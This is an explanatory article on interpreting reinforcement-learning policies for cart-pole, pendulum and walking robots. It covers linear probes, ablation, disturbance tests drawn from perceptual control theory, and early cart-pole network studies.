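# Interpreting reinforcement learning policies on balancing and locomotion tasks

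## The tasks, the policies and the ways of looking inside them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A neural network trained this way to balance a pole or make a simulated body walk often does the task well, but nobody can tell how it works by reading its weights. There may be a hundred thousand or more of these numbers, and none is labelled "lean of the pole" or "forward speed".

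Interpretability research tries to label the parts of a policy network after training. Balancing and walking suit this work because the simulator computes the physics exactly, so a researcher can log the true pole angle at every instant alongside the activation of every neuron. A neuron is a unit that adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a fixed function, and the result is its activation. Researchers often ask whether single neurons carry the physical quantities or each quantity is spread over many neurons. They also ask whether the network acts to control a quantity found inside it or only passes its value along.

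The policy is the trained network that turns observations into actions. A state variable is a physical quantity of the simulated system, such as pole angle or forward speed.

### Three families of tasks

Cart-pole is the oldest of these tasks; Barto, Sutton and Anderson described it in 1983. An unmotorized hinge joins a pole to a cart on a frictionless track. Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, a documentation page for Gymnasium, a free library of training tasks, defines a version in which the policy receives four numbers at every step: cart position, cart velocity, pole angle and the pole's angular velocity. The policy then pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. Every step earns a reward of +1. An episode (one attempt) ends in failure if the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track. Otherwise, it ends after 500 steps.

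A step with the pole at 11 degrees gets the same +1 reward as a step with the pole upright, and a cart that wanders 2 units off centre loses no reward unless it later runs off the track. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how tightly a given policy holds the cart in place.

The pendulum is a rod with one end fixed in space, and the policy applies a torque (a turning force) between −2 and 2 newton-metres. That is too weak to lift the rod straight up from hanging, so the policy has to rock it back and forth first. Farama Foundation's *Pendulum* gives the policy the cosine and sine of the angle θ, with zero at upright, together with the angular velocity. The reward at each step is

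r = −(θ² + 0.1 × angular velocity² + 0.001 × torque²)

and its best possible value is zero, for a rod that stands still and upright under no torque. Here the reward does grade the angle. Being 0.1 radians off upright costs 0.01 per step, while applying the full torque costs only 0.004, so effort is nearly free.

Simulated walkers have more joints and can fall in more ways. Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* describes a body with a torso and two legs that moves in a vertical plane. The policy applies torques to its six hinges. The policy's 17 inputs are the torso's height and angle, the six joint angles, the rates of change of these eight quantities, and the torso's forward velocity. The reward is the forward speed plus a bonus of 1 per step for staying up, minus a small penalty for large torques. By default, the episode ends if the torso's height leaves the range 0.8 to 2.0 metres or its angle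 exceeds 1 radian in either direction. Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* describes a similar planar runner, also with 17 inputs and six torques, whose reward grows with the distance it covers.

Policies for real legged robots usually take a command as well. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the four-legged robot ANYmal to follow a commanded velocity over slopes, stairs and obstacles. Their policy receives the body's linear and angular velocity, the direction of gravity (which amounts to body orientation), joint angles and velocities, its own previous actions and 108 measurements of the terrain. The main reward term is exp(−error²/0.25), where the error is the gap between commanded and actual velocity in metres per second. An error of 0.1 gives 96% of the maximum and an error of 0.5 gives 37%.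 Going too fast reduces this reward as much as going too slow by the same amount, whereas the reward in Walker2D keeps rising with forward speed, so a policy trained there learns to go as fast as it can rather than to hold a given speed.

The actions differ too. ANYmal's policy outputs desired joint angles, and a simple feedback rule turns these into torques. Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025), in *MuJoCo Playground*, a newer collection of robot training tasks, write the rule out:

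torque = k_p × (desired angle − actual angle) − k_d × joint velocity

This loop acts like a damped spring that helps hold a knee at its angle. Because the loop is outside the network, analyzing the network's neurons will not reveal its contribution.

### Learning from reward

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the aim of training as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards over an episode. The network has to try actions because nobody tells it which ones are right, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights according to what follows.

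The most direct method is the policy gradient, which goes back to Williams (1992) and his REINFORCE algorithm, by the account in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent*. The policy outputs a probability for each action and draws one at random. Write G for the reward that the policy collects from that step onwards. The algorithm then shifts the weights in the direction of

G × gradient of log(probability of the action taken)

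summed over the steps of the episode. Say a cart-pole policy pushes right with probability 0.6 in some situation, and the pole then stays up for another 300 steps where 200 is typical. The update makes the push to the right a little more probable in that situation. If the pole fell after 50 steps, the update should make it less probable, so in practice the algorithm subtracts the typical result from G. A second network, the critic, often supplies that estimate by learning to predict future reward. It has no role once training is over.

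Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a refinement that limits how far one update can move the policy, trained both robot controllers above. It alternates between collecting experience with the current weights and updating them. Rudin and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated robots for 24 steps per update, which gave 98,304 samples each time, and made 1,500 updates in under 20 minutes on a single graphics processor. They also pushed the robots at random every ten seconds and varied the friction of the ground, so the policy would have to cope with both.

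The training procedure uses only actions and rewards, so it does not determine where in the network the pole angle is represented, or whether the angle has a separate representation at all.

### Networks with and without memory

A feedforward policy computes its action from the current observation alone. The numbers pass through a few layers of neurons and come out as an action, and nothing remains for the next step. The policies of Zakka and colleagues have this form, with three hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 512, 256 and 128 neurons. A recurrent policy also has an internal state h, which it updates at each step from the old state and the new observation:

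h(now) = f(h(previous), observation), and action = g(h(now))

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) and long short-term memory (LSTM) are common designs for f. In both, learned gates control how much of the old state the network keeps at each step. Researchers can also study a recurrent network as a dynamical system and look for its fixed points, which are internal states that stay the same when the input is constant.

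Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, restate the standard result that some memoryless policy is optimal if the observation reveals the full state. The standard cart-pole and pendulum tasks meet that condition. Memory starts to matter when the observation omits part of the state, as in a pendulum variant in *ODE-based Recurrent Model-free Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (2023) that hides the angular velocity. A single angle of 0.15 radians does not reveal which way the rod is moving. If the angle was 0.10 radians 0.05 seconds earlier, the angular velocity was about 1 radian per second. A recurrent network can learn to infer this, but a strictly feedforward one cannot.

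The distinction between policies with and without memory is less clear for robots. Zakka and colleagues feed the previous action back in as an input, which gives a feedforward policy a little information about the past. Rudin and colleagues tried adding memory so that their policy could track the slow response of ANYmal's motors, but found no gain in final performance.

### Observed, unmeasured and regulated variables

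An observed variable is a state variable that the policy receives as input. An unmeasured variable is one that the policy does not receive and could only infer from its history of inputs. A regulated variable, also called a controlled variable in control theory, is a quantity that the policy's actions hold near some value despite disturbances. A variable can be both observed and regulated.

| Task | Observed | Unmeasured | Likely regulated |
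|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Cart position | Pole angular velocity, in versions that withhold it | Pole angle |
| Pendulum | Angle, as cosine and sine | Angular velocity, in versions that withhold it | Angle, near upright |
| Walker2D | Joint angles | Distance travelled | Torso height |
| Robot with commanded speed | Joint velocities | Contact forces at the feet | Forward speed |

Only some of the unmeasured entries matter for walking. Walker2D omits the torso's horizontal position by default. A policy could recover it only by adding up forward velocity since the start, and knowing it would not help the policy walk. Contact forces do matter, but in Zakka and colleagues' training runs only the critic receives them, not the policy, because the critic never has to run on the real robot.

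The last column uses the word "likely" because its entries are inferred from the rewards and failure rules, which show what a successful policy should regulate. Finding out whether a particular network regulates a quantity requires a disturbance test, in which the experimenter pushes the quantity and checks whether the policy's actions cancel the push.

### Five tools

The simplest way to look inside a policy is to correlate a neuron's activation with a variable. Suppose the pole angle at four moments is −4, −2, 2 and 4 degrees, and a neuron's activations at those moments are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The correlation is 0.99, so the neuron appears to track the angle. A neuron with activations 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8 has a correlation of zero, although it tracks how far the pole leans, regardless of direction. Crediting a neuron with a variable it does not track is just as easy. In a walking body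 nearly everything repeats once per stride, so a neuron that follows the left knee will also correlate with the right hip.

A linear probe takes a whole layer at once. It is a linear regression, fitted after training, that predicts a variable as a weighted sum of the layer's activations plus a constant. The usual score is R², the share of the variable's variance that the probe predicts:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

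For the four angles above, the denominator is 16 + 4 + 4 + 16 = 40. A probe that predicts −3, −2, 2 and 3 has squared errors of 1, 0, 0 and 1, so its R² is 1 − 2/40 = 0.95. A probe that always predicts the mean scores 0. A probe that predicts 4, 2, −2 and −4 gets every sign wrong and scores 1 − 160/40 = −3. Negative scores can appear because careful researchers fit the probe on some of the data and score it on the rest. A variable is decodable if a probe can recover it. This is a weaker property than being used by the network, which requires that changing the variable's internal representation changes the network's output accordingly.

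Principal component analysis (PCA) uses only a layer's activity, with no other variable to compare it against. It finds the direction in which the activity varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variance, and so on. For example, if two neurons have activations (3, 3), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−3, −3) at four moments, the diagonal along which both rise together accounts for 90% of the variance and the other diagonal for 10%, so one number per moment describes the pair fairly well. The reduction can be much larger for a layer of 128 neurons in a walking policy, and a plot of the first two components may show the gait as a closed loop. However, PCA does not identify what each component represents, and a direction with little variance can still strongly affect the action.

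None of this measures effects on the output, but gradient attribution does. It takes the derivative of the action with respect to a neuron's activation or an input, which shows how much the action would change if that value rose very slightly. Suppose a pendulum policy computes torque = 2 × tanh(3h) from a neuron's activation h, where tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. At h = 0 the gradient is 6. At h = 1 the torque is 1.99, close to its limit, and the gradient is about 0.06 because the curve is nearly flat. Judging by the gradient alone, one would conclude that the neuron hardly matters at h = 1, even though it is producing all of the torque.

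Ablation catches this case. Researchers fix chosen neurons at a constant value and observe what behaviour is lost. Fixing h at zero in the same policy reduces the torque from 1.99 to zero. Ablation can also be tested over a whole episode. If a cart-pole policy still keeps the pole up but now lets the cart drift off the end of the track, the ablated neuron had something to do with cart position. Zero is not always a suitable constant. A neuron whose activation stays around 5 never outputs zero in normal running, so forcing it there may break the network for reasons unrelated to what the neuron carries. Many researchers therefore use the neuron's average instead. Ablation can also miss a neuron's role when another neuron carries the same signal, because removing either one may change nothing.

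### Localized and distributed encodings

An encoding is localized if one or a few identifiable neurons carry the variable, and distributed if a pattern over many neurons carries it and no single neuron is enough. The variable can be perfectly decodable either way.

Let x be a pendulum's angle from upright and v its angular velocity, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose the two are uncorrelated. In network A, neuron 1 outputs x and neuron 2 outputs v. Network B has the same code, rotated:

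neuron 1 = 0.6x + 0.8v
neuron 2 = −0.8x + 0.6v

When the pendulum leans right and is momentarily still (x = 1, v = 0), network B's activations are 0.6 and −0.8. When it leans left while moving right (x = −1, v = 1.5), they are 0.6 and 1.7. Neuron 1 has the same activation in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine the angle. But 0.6 × neuron 1 − 0.8 × neuron 2 equals x for every x and v, giving 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 in the first case and 0.36 − 1.36 = −1 in the second. A linear probe for x therefore scores R² = 1 on both neurons together, 0.36 on neuron 1 alone and 0.64 on neuron 2 alone.

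Suppose good balancing requires torque = −2x − v, where x is the pendulum's angle and v its velocity. In network A, neuron 1 carries x and neuron 2 carries v, with output weights of −2 and −1. In network B, the neurons carry 0.6x + 0.8v and −0.8x + 0.6v, with output weights of −2 and +1. Both networks produce the same torque in every situation, so the reward does not favour either. Fixing neuron 1 at zero in network A leaves a torque of −v, which removes the response to the angle and keeps the response to velocity. The same ablation in network B leaves −0.8x + 0.6v. The response to the angle is weaker, and the response to velocity has changed sign, so it now pushes the pendulum in the direction it is already moving. An experimenter who saw only the resulting fall would have no good reason to call neuron 1 an angle neuron or a velocity neuron.

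Neurons in real networks are nonlinear (many output zero for any negative sum), so a network cannot rotate its code quite this freely, and it may still tend to encode variables in individual neurons. How strong this tendency is in a trained policy has to be measured, and the result also depends on which variable is examined. A neuron that outputs 2x + v mixes angle and velocity, but it fully encodes, on its own, the torque that the policy is about to apply.

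Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) quantify this distinction in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*. Their mutual information gap compares the neuron that is most informative about a factor with the second most informative. For the angle in network A, the gap is as wide as it can be because neuron 2 carries no information about x. In network B, the gap is smaller because each neuron carries some of the information. Their own factors are stretches of behaviour, which they describe by thresholds on state variables, such as an angle below one value and a velocity above another. They start from the view that each neuron should carry one factor.

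## How to tell a regulated quantity from one that is only observed

Finding neurons that encode a variable doesn't show that the policy regulates it. A cart-pole network may encode the cart's position, in one neuron or fifty, and still let the cart roll wherever balancing the pole takes it. Psychologists face a similar problem when they watch a person or an animal and try to determine which of the many effects of its actions it is acting to maintain.

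### The test for the controlled variable

William Powers founded perceptual control theory, which holds that people and animals act to keep what they sense at preferred values. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, starts from two facts about any such system. Its action depends on the quantity it senses, and that quantity depends on the action plus whatever disturbances come from outside. Solving the two together gives

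remaining change = change expected with no resistance / (1 − loop gain)

The loop gain measures how much a small change in the sensed quantity affects that same quantity through the action. It is negative when the action opposes the change. With a loop gain of zero, the disturbance has its full effect. Powers had people use a control stick to steady a bar of light on a screen, and he estimated that their loop gains were typically −30 or stronger. At −30, the disturbance has 1/31 of its full effect, or about 3%.

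In the test for the controlled variable, which Powers and the psychologist Richard Marken both used, the experimenter disturbs a proposed variable, works out how far it would move if nothing resisted, and compares that with how far it does move. Suppose a car with cruise control is doing 100 km/h when it meets a hill that would slow it to 80 with the throttle fixed. If it slows only to 99.4, something has cancelled 97% of the disturbance, and speed is a good candidate for a regulated variable. The throttle moves a long way on the same hill, so throttle position is not regulated. Cruise control doesn't need a sensor for the slope. Negative feedback can compensate for a disturbance without measuring it (Moore, 2016, *PCT and Beyond*), so a policy can resist wind or a slippery floor that isn't among its inputs.

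A simulator makes it easy to predict what a push would do if the policy did not respond. The experimenter copies the state of the simulation, applies the push, and replays the actions that the policy took in the run without a push. Any difference between this replay and a run in which the policy can respond to the push is due to the policy's response. The comparison is needed because some quantities return to their earlier values even if the policy does not respond. A hanging pendulum swings back after a push with no torque applied, and a feedback rule outside the network makes ANYmal's joints resist being moved. The push also has to be small enough for the policy to cancel. A pendulum policy's torque is limited, so a strong enough push will overcome it however well the policy regulates the angle.

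Without such a test, it is hard to tell from behaviour what is being controlled. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) showed people a video of two pens pulling on opposite ends of a knotted rubber band over a whiteboard. The person on the left was keeping the knot over a dot, and their pen left a winding line as a side effect. None of the 102 viewers in the first study worked out the instruction, and many thought the person was drawing something. In a later study, 5 of the 40 viewers told to watch the knot gave the right answer, compared with 4 of the 39 told to watch the pen. Most viewers failed to recognize that the knot's position was being controlled even when they were watching it. A researcher could easily make the same mistake with a policy, by finding a neuron that tracks the controlled variable but not recognizing that the policy controls it.

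The disturbance test can show that a policy regulates a pendulum's angle, but the experimenter has to examine the network to learn how. Mistaking the relation between disturbance and response for a law about the controller's internals is what Powers calls a behavioural illusion. For example, a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head turns its head to follow a moving bug. Plotting head angle against bug angle gives a straight line for any bird that keeps the bug centred, whatever its nervous system is like, because the geometry of vision fixes how far the head has to turn. Similarly, when a steady wind exerts a torque of 0.5 newton-metres on an upright pendulum, every policy that holds the pendulum still must apply −0.5, whatever its weights.

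### Optical velocity or optical acceleration

Two candidate variables often move together, and when they do, an ordinary disturbance can't show which one is regulated. The best-known example is the outfielder problem of how a baseball player knows where to run to catch a fly ball.

Let the ball's height in the fielder's view be the tangent of its angle above the horizon, which is its height divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. Without air resistance, a ball that lands after T seconds has height ½g·t·(T − t) at time t, where g is the acceleration of gravity. If its horizontal speed is u, its distance from a fielder standing at the landing point is u·(T − t). The ratio is g·t/(2u), so the image rises with constant optical velocity and zero optical acceleration. A fielder could reach the ball by running to keep the velocity at some fixed value or to keep the acceleration at zero,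 and on an easy catch both quantities will look equally well controlled.

Holding velocity at one value also keeps acceleration at zero, but zero acceleration is compatible with any constant velocity, including one that leads to a missed ball. *Comparison of Baseball Catching Models*, a simulation on Marken's MindReadings website, includes one fielder that controls velocity and another that controls acceleration. The velocity controller keeps acceleration near zero as a side effect. The acceleration controller often holds velocity at the wrong value, or lets it rise at the start and end of the flight, and it misses many balls that the velocity controller catches.

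That result concerns two computer models, one of which Marken advocates. *Chasin' choppers* (Shaffer, Marken and colleagues, 2013) tested people, using toy helicopters instead of a ball. A helicopter's unpredictable path affects the rival optical variables differently, whereas a ball's regular arc does not. The researchers tracked pursuer and helicopter, compared the data with models, and ruled out optical acceleration. A model that controls optical velocity best matched how people moved over the ground, but a rival model, in which the pursuer keeps the target's image moving along straight segments, best matched the image's path. The experiment therefore favoured velocity over acceleration but did not establish which variable people control. Earlier, *Catching fly balls in virtual reality* (Fink, Foo and Warren, 2009) had described the outfielder problem as unresolved and included the cancelling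 of optical acceleration among the theories still being considered.

When a walking policy has a steady gait, torso height, torso angle and forward speed all stay within narrow ranges. A shove from behind disturbs all three at once, so finding out which one the policy regulates requires a disturbance that moves only one of them.

### Two cart-pole policies

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. It uses a simplified cart-pole in which the policy sets the cart's acceleration a directly, instead of choosing between two fixed pushes. The pole's lean to the right is θ, in radians, and its angular velocity is ω. The cart's position is x, in metres to the right of the middle, and its velocity is v. Both policies receive all four values as input.

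policy A: a = 30θ + 10ω
policy B: a = 30θ + 10ω + x + 2v

If a pole has an effective length of one metre and gravity is rounded to 10 m/s², the pole's angular acceleration at small leans is 10θ − a. Both policies keep the pole upright.

A brief shove gives the cart a velocity of 0.2 metres per second to the right. The pole's base moves right, so the pole tips left, and both policies drive the cart left to get back under it. The pole never leans more than about a degree. But policy A leaves the cart rolling left at 0.1 metres per second, and after ten seconds it is 0.95 metres from the middle, while policy B has returned it to within a millimetre of the middle. If nothing had resisted the shove, the cart would have ended up 2 metres to the right. Policy A also departs from that prediction, so to count as regulated, a variable must return to where it was as well as depart from the prediction.

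| Test of cart position | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on an early layer | May decode it almost perfectly | May decode it almost perfectly |
| Change the network's internal value for position | Action stays the same | Action changes |
| Shove the cart and wait ten seconds | 0.95 m off and moving away | Back in the middle |
| Reward at 50 steps per second | 500 | 500 |

The probe cannot separate the two policies, because position may be decodable in both although only policy B uses it.

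How long the experimenter records also matters. Suppose the experimenter sets the cart down half a metre to the right of the middle with everything at rest. Policy A does nothing, and the cart stays there. Policy B first accelerates the cart away from the middle at 0.5 metres per second squared. This tips the pole to the left, and catching the pole then carries the cart left. An experimenter who recorded only the first few actions would conclude that policy B makes the disturbance worse.

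Testing with only one kind of push can also make an unregulated quantity look regulated. If policy A's coefficient on θ were 510 instead of 30, the drift after the original shove would be 0.004 metres per second, or 2% of the push, and cart velocity would seem tightly regulated. But if the cart and pole start out moving together at 0.2 metres per second, with the pole upright and not rotating, policy A takes no action and the cart keeps rolling. The original shove disturbed the pole, and the cart nearly stopped as a side effect of policy A correcting it.

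A policy can also use a variable without regulating it. ANYmal's policy receives measurements of the terrain, and it would make sense for the robot to step differently when they change, but the robot can't change the height of the stairs. Changing the network's internal value for stair height should alter the robot's actions, which would show that the policy uses the height. A search for disturbances in stair height that the policy cancels would find none.

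### What the reward leaves open

Reading the reward function doesn't reveal which quantity a cart-pole policy regulates. The reward doesn't specify a variable to regulate, and both policies in the example earn the full reward after a modest shove, so training could produce either.

A reward that names a variable is better evidence that the policy regulates it, but not proof. Marken's *Just Following Instructions* describes a demonstration in which a person appears to control the size of a disk on a screen as long as a neighbouring context disk stays the same. When the context disk varies, it becomes clear that the person is controlling a relationship between the two disks. Marken concludes that an instructor has to test what the other person is controlling, rather than assume it from the instruction.

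A walking policy rewarded for moving at a commanded speed, and trained only on flat ground with constant friction, could similarly learn one stride rate for each commanded speed and never correct an error. Its logged speed would match the command almost perfectly until the robot met a slope. Rudin and colleagues trained on slopes and stairs and pushed their robots at random, so this shortcut would earn much less reward. That is a reason to expect their policy to regulate speed, but a disturbance test would still have to confirm it.

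The regulated quantity may also be one that no designer wrote down. Engineers commonly build controllers from the formula that Moore gives for a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

action = K_P × error + K_I × (accumulated error) + K_D × (rate of change of error)

The three K's are constants, and K_I is often zero. Policy A has this form, with the pole's lean as the error. It can be rewritten as a = 10 × (3θ + ω), so it responds only to the sum of three times the angle and the angular velocity. If the pole leans 2 degrees to the right while returning at 6 degrees per second, the sum is 3 × 2 − 6 = 0, and the policy does nothing at that instant even though the pole is leaning. It does act when the pole is upright but tipping at 6 degrees per second, because the sum is then not zero. While the sum stays at zero, ω equals −3θ and the lean shrinks to 37% of its size every third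 of a second, so holding the sum at zero also brings the angle toward zero.

An experimenter who tested only the angle would find that the policy sometimes does not respond to a lean and sometimes responds when the pole is upright, and might attribute this to noise. To test whether the policy responds to the sum of angle and velocity, the experimenter can change both while keeping the sum constant, and check whether the action also stays constant. Even a plausible combination needs this test, because researchers have decoded a pendulum's energy, which also combines angle and velocity, from a policy that does not use it.

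### Why good control can lower a probe's score

A probe's R² is 1 minus the ratio of the error's variance to the variable's own variance, so it depends on how much the variable moves. If a researcher probes a layer for pole angle and cart position and gets R² values of 0.31 and 0.99, it can therefore be quite wrong to conclude that the network hardly represents the angle and represents the position very well.

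The better a policy controls a variable, the less variance remains for a probe to predict, so a probe can score lower on a regulated variable than on a neglected one. Suppose a policy keeps the pole's angle to a standard deviation of 0.6 degrees, and the probe's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. Then R² = 1 − 0.25/0.36 = 0.31. If the same policy lets the cart's position wander with a standard deviation of 0.5 units, and the probe's error there has a standard deviation of 0.05 units, then R² = 1 − 0.0025/0.25 = 0.99.

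The effect rarely appears in the first layer of a standard cart-pole network, because that layer receives the exact angle and a probe's error there is tiny. The effect becomes serious when sensors are noisy, when the probe reads a deeper layer that may have discarded some of the detail, or when the variable is unmeasured and the network can only estimate it.

The remedy is to make the variable vary more. If the experimenter pushes the pole often enough to raise the angle's standard deviation to 3 degrees and the probe's error stays at 0.5 degrees, R² rises to 1 − 0.25/9 = 0.97, even though the network hasn't changed. Reporting the error in degrees or metres next to R² also helps. Half a degree is a small error for a pole that may lean 12 degrees before the episode ends, which is not apparent from a score of 0.31.

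Correlations between a variable and the action can also mislead. According to an article in The Psychologist, perceptual control theory predicts that a well-controlled input will have no reliable statistical relationship with the output. This can hold for a controller that accumulates error over time, because its present action depends on a long history and very little on the present value. A weak correlation between pole angle and action is therefore poor evidence that a recurrent policy ignores the angle. The prediction does not apply to a deterministic feedforward policy, whose action is a fixed function of the current observation.

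### Controls for a probe

A probe's score can also be too high, because the probe is itself a trained model and can fit noise if it reads from enough neurons. A linear probe on 128 neurons has 129 adjustable numbers, including its constant, so it can generally fit any values exactly on 129 moments of data. On 1,000 moments, it will still score an R² of about 0.13 on pure noise if the researcher scores it on the data used to fit it.

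To check a probe's score, the researcher randomly reassigns the variable's values to different moments, fits the probe again, and counts only the margin by which the real score beats the shuffled one. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a similar control in 2019 for probes of language networks, giving each word a random label and comparing the probe's accuracy on real and random labels. In walking data, posture changes smoothly and repeats every stride. Shuffling single moments destroys that smoothness, which makes the shuffled score too easy to beat. Pairing the activations from one episode with the variable from another keeps the rhythm and removes only the true correspondence. The researcher should also score the probe on whole held-out episodes, because a single held-out moment is nearly identical to its neighbours in the fitting data.

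Shuffling cannot show whether training put the information there, so the probe must also be run on an untrained network with the same architecture and inputs but random weights. If 64 neurons with random weights receive cart position, cart velocity, pole angle and angular velocity, a linear probe will usually recover all four with R² close to 1. An R² of 0.99 for pole angle in a trained cart-pole network therefore does not show that the network learned anything about poles.

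McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) encountered this with a robot arm in *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*. They trained policies in the Kuka environment of the physics simulator PyBullet, where a gripper has to lift an object out of a tray. One group of policies received camera images. The other received camera images compressed into short lists of numbers, called latent codes, by a separate network trained beforehand on 10,000 images. They recorded the activations of each policy's last shared layer of 64 neurons during three successful episodes, reduced them to three dimensions with PCA, and coloured each point by its reward.

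In both trained policies, points with similar rewards lay close together. An untrained policy that received latent codes showed a similar level of structure under four different schemes for drawing its random weights, but one that received images did not. McInroe and colleagues concluded that the latent codes were already organized before they reached the policy. The structure in the trained latent-code policy is therefore not evidence of learning, but the structure in the trained image policy plausibly is.

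The similarity between the trained and untrained networks was judged by eye from the plots, not measured with a probe. Colouring by reward is also a coarse measure. Until the gripper succeeds, the reward mainly reflects its distance from the object, which changes smoothly as the arm moves, so neighbouring moments would tend to get similar colours in many networks. The task was lifting objects, not balancing, but the warning applies more strongly to balancing because a cart-pole or pendulum policy usually receives the state variables themselves, which are better organized than any compressed image.

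For a recurrent policy, the untrained network used for comparison has to be recurrent too. A recurrent network with random weights can retain a fading trace of its recent inputs, and a probe may extract a velocity from the trace of two successive angles. Decoding an unmeasured velocity from a trained recurrent policy is therefore evidence of learning only to the extent that the probe scores higher than it does on the same network before training.

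## Cart-pole networks: hidden units and recovered formulas

The best-known early neural controller for cart-pole can be interpreted without a probe because its designers fixed the representation by hand. *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) used two artificial neurons, one to choose the push and one to predict failure. *Learning and Problem Solving with Multilayer Connectionist Systems* (Anderson, 1986) explains that the designers divided the space of cart positions, cart velocities, pole angles and angular velocities into 162 boxes and gave each neuron one input per box. The input for the current box was 1 and the other 161 were 0, so a neuron's weighted sum was the weight for that box.

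This encoding is localized by design. Setting one of the action neuron's weights to zero would make the push random in that box and change nothing elsewhere. But each input stands for a combination of all four variables, so none stands for pole angle alone. A pole leaning to the right can switch on any of many inputs, depending on its angular velocity and the cart's position and velocity. A linear probe could group those inputs to recover only the range that the angle falls in, because every state within a box produces the same 162 numbers.

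The boxes also do not determine what the controller regulates. Selfridge, Sutton and Barto gave the same learner altered versions of the task in *Training and Tracking in Robotics* (1985). One version added a penalty, a tenth as large as the penalty for failure, for having the pole within 1 degree of vertical. The share of time the pole spent there fell from 22% to 8%. With the same 162 boxes, the learner could balance the pole close to vertical or mostly keep it away from vertical. Even 22% is low for a controller that one might describe as holding the pole upright.

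Selfridge and colleagues also ran something close to a disturbance test. They made the push stronger in one direction (12 newtons) than in the other (8), roughly as if the track were tilted. A controller trained with one tilt did not work well with the opposite one. After several rounds of training on each, a single set of weights could balance the pole with either tilt, so feedback from the four state variables was enough to handle both.

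### Anderson's hidden units

How well the boxes work depends on where the designer draws them. In *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations*, Anderson (1987) replaced the boxes with hidden units and reported the features they learned. He trained an action network (the policy) and an evaluation network (the critic), each with five hidden units and direct connections from its inputs to its output. The only feedback was a signal of −1 when the pole fell past 12 degrees or the cart hit the end of the track.

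Without hidden units, the system averaged about 16 steps per trial at the end of 500,000 steps of training, barely more than the 12 steps that random pushes achieve. With hidden units, it averaged about 120,000. Anderson's analysis suggests that this gap comes from the critic's hidden units rather than the policy's.

He plotted the output of individual units against pole angle and angular velocity. One unit in the critic had a high output when both were large, which he summarized as the pole "falling to the right". The critic needs a unit like this because failure is likely on both sides, and a weighted sum of the inputs cannot be low at both ends and high in the middle. The invented numbers below show how one hidden unit can solve the problem. The variable s combines angle and angular velocity, and runs from −1 (falling left) to 1 (falling right).

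| State | Direct connections (−3s) | Hidden unit's output | Its contribution (6 × output) | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling left | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Balanced | 0 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Falling right | −3 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

The signs match Anderson's result, in which angle and velocity lowered the evaluation through the direct connections and the hidden unit raised it. In this example, the peak disappears unless the unit is more than half on when the pole is balanced. "Not falling to the left" would therefore describe the unit at least as well as Anderson's phrase, which he warned was only a label for illustration.

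The unit he plotted from the policy had also learned a feature, but by the end of the run it had no significant effect on the action probabilities. He suggested that it may have helped early in training, until the direct connections learned to do the same job. They could do so because a linear function of the four variables is enough to balance the pole. Anyone who looked only at that unit's responses could have wrongly concluded that the trained policy still used the feature.

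We learn more about the policy's behaviour from Anderson's plots of its output. In most states, the probability of pushing right is close to 0 or 1, and the boundary between the two runs diagonally across the plane of angle and angular velocity. If the pole is slightly left of vertical but swinging up, the policy pushes right, much as policy A would in the earlier example.

The boundary also shifts with the cart's position. When the cart is near the right end of the track, the policy balances the pole a little to the left of vertical. Holding it there takes mostly left pushes, which bring the cart back toward the middle. The trained policy therefore uses the cart's position and probably regulates it too, although Anderson did not report shoving the cart to check.

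### 74,000 networks described by 32 numbers each

In *Agent Embeddings*, Chang, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2019) trained 74,000 cart-pole networks and looked for structure across them. Each network had a single hidden layer of 30 units and 212 weights in total. They varied the training time, settings and random seeds, so the collection included many bad networks. They measured quality by survival time, the average number of steps before an episode ended, capped at 200. About 25,600 networks lasted 50 steps or fewer, and about 28,900 lasted more than 150.

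They then fitted a variational autoencoder to the weights. Its encoder network compresses a cart-pole network's 212 weights into 32 numbers, called latent dimensions, and its decoder network turns 32 such numbers back into 212 weights. Feeding the decoder new sets of 32 numbers produces new cart-pole networks that have never been trained on the task. A sample of 200 lasted 137 steps on average, compared with 107 for the original collection, so the 32 numbers preserve much of what makes a network work.

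The meaning of the latent dimensions is less clear. Chang and colleagues interpolated linearly between the 32 numbers of one network and those of another, and tested the networks in between. In many cases, survival time rose from the worse network to the better one and kept rising for some distance past the better one. In many other cases, the networks in between were far worse or far better than both originals.

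Chang and colleagues did not compare the latent dimensions with pole angle or any other physical variable. The dimensions could not encode the current pole angle, because each set of 32 numbers describes a whole network, whose weights stay fixed while the angle changes at every step. A dimension could at most track how strongly a network responds to pole angle. They could have tested this easily by measuring the responses of the complete networks that the decoder produces.

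Chang and colleagues compared hidden units between networks by running ten good and ten bad networks from the decoder on 10,000 states and matching units whose activations correlated. They matched the units twice, once giving each unit its own partner and once letting units share partners. They defined the distance between two networks as the difference between the two results, summed over units. In the hidden layer, this distance averaged 2.75 among good networks and 3.13 among bad ones. At the output, it averaged 0.32 and 0.09, respectively. They concluded that good networks learn similar representations but make different decisions.

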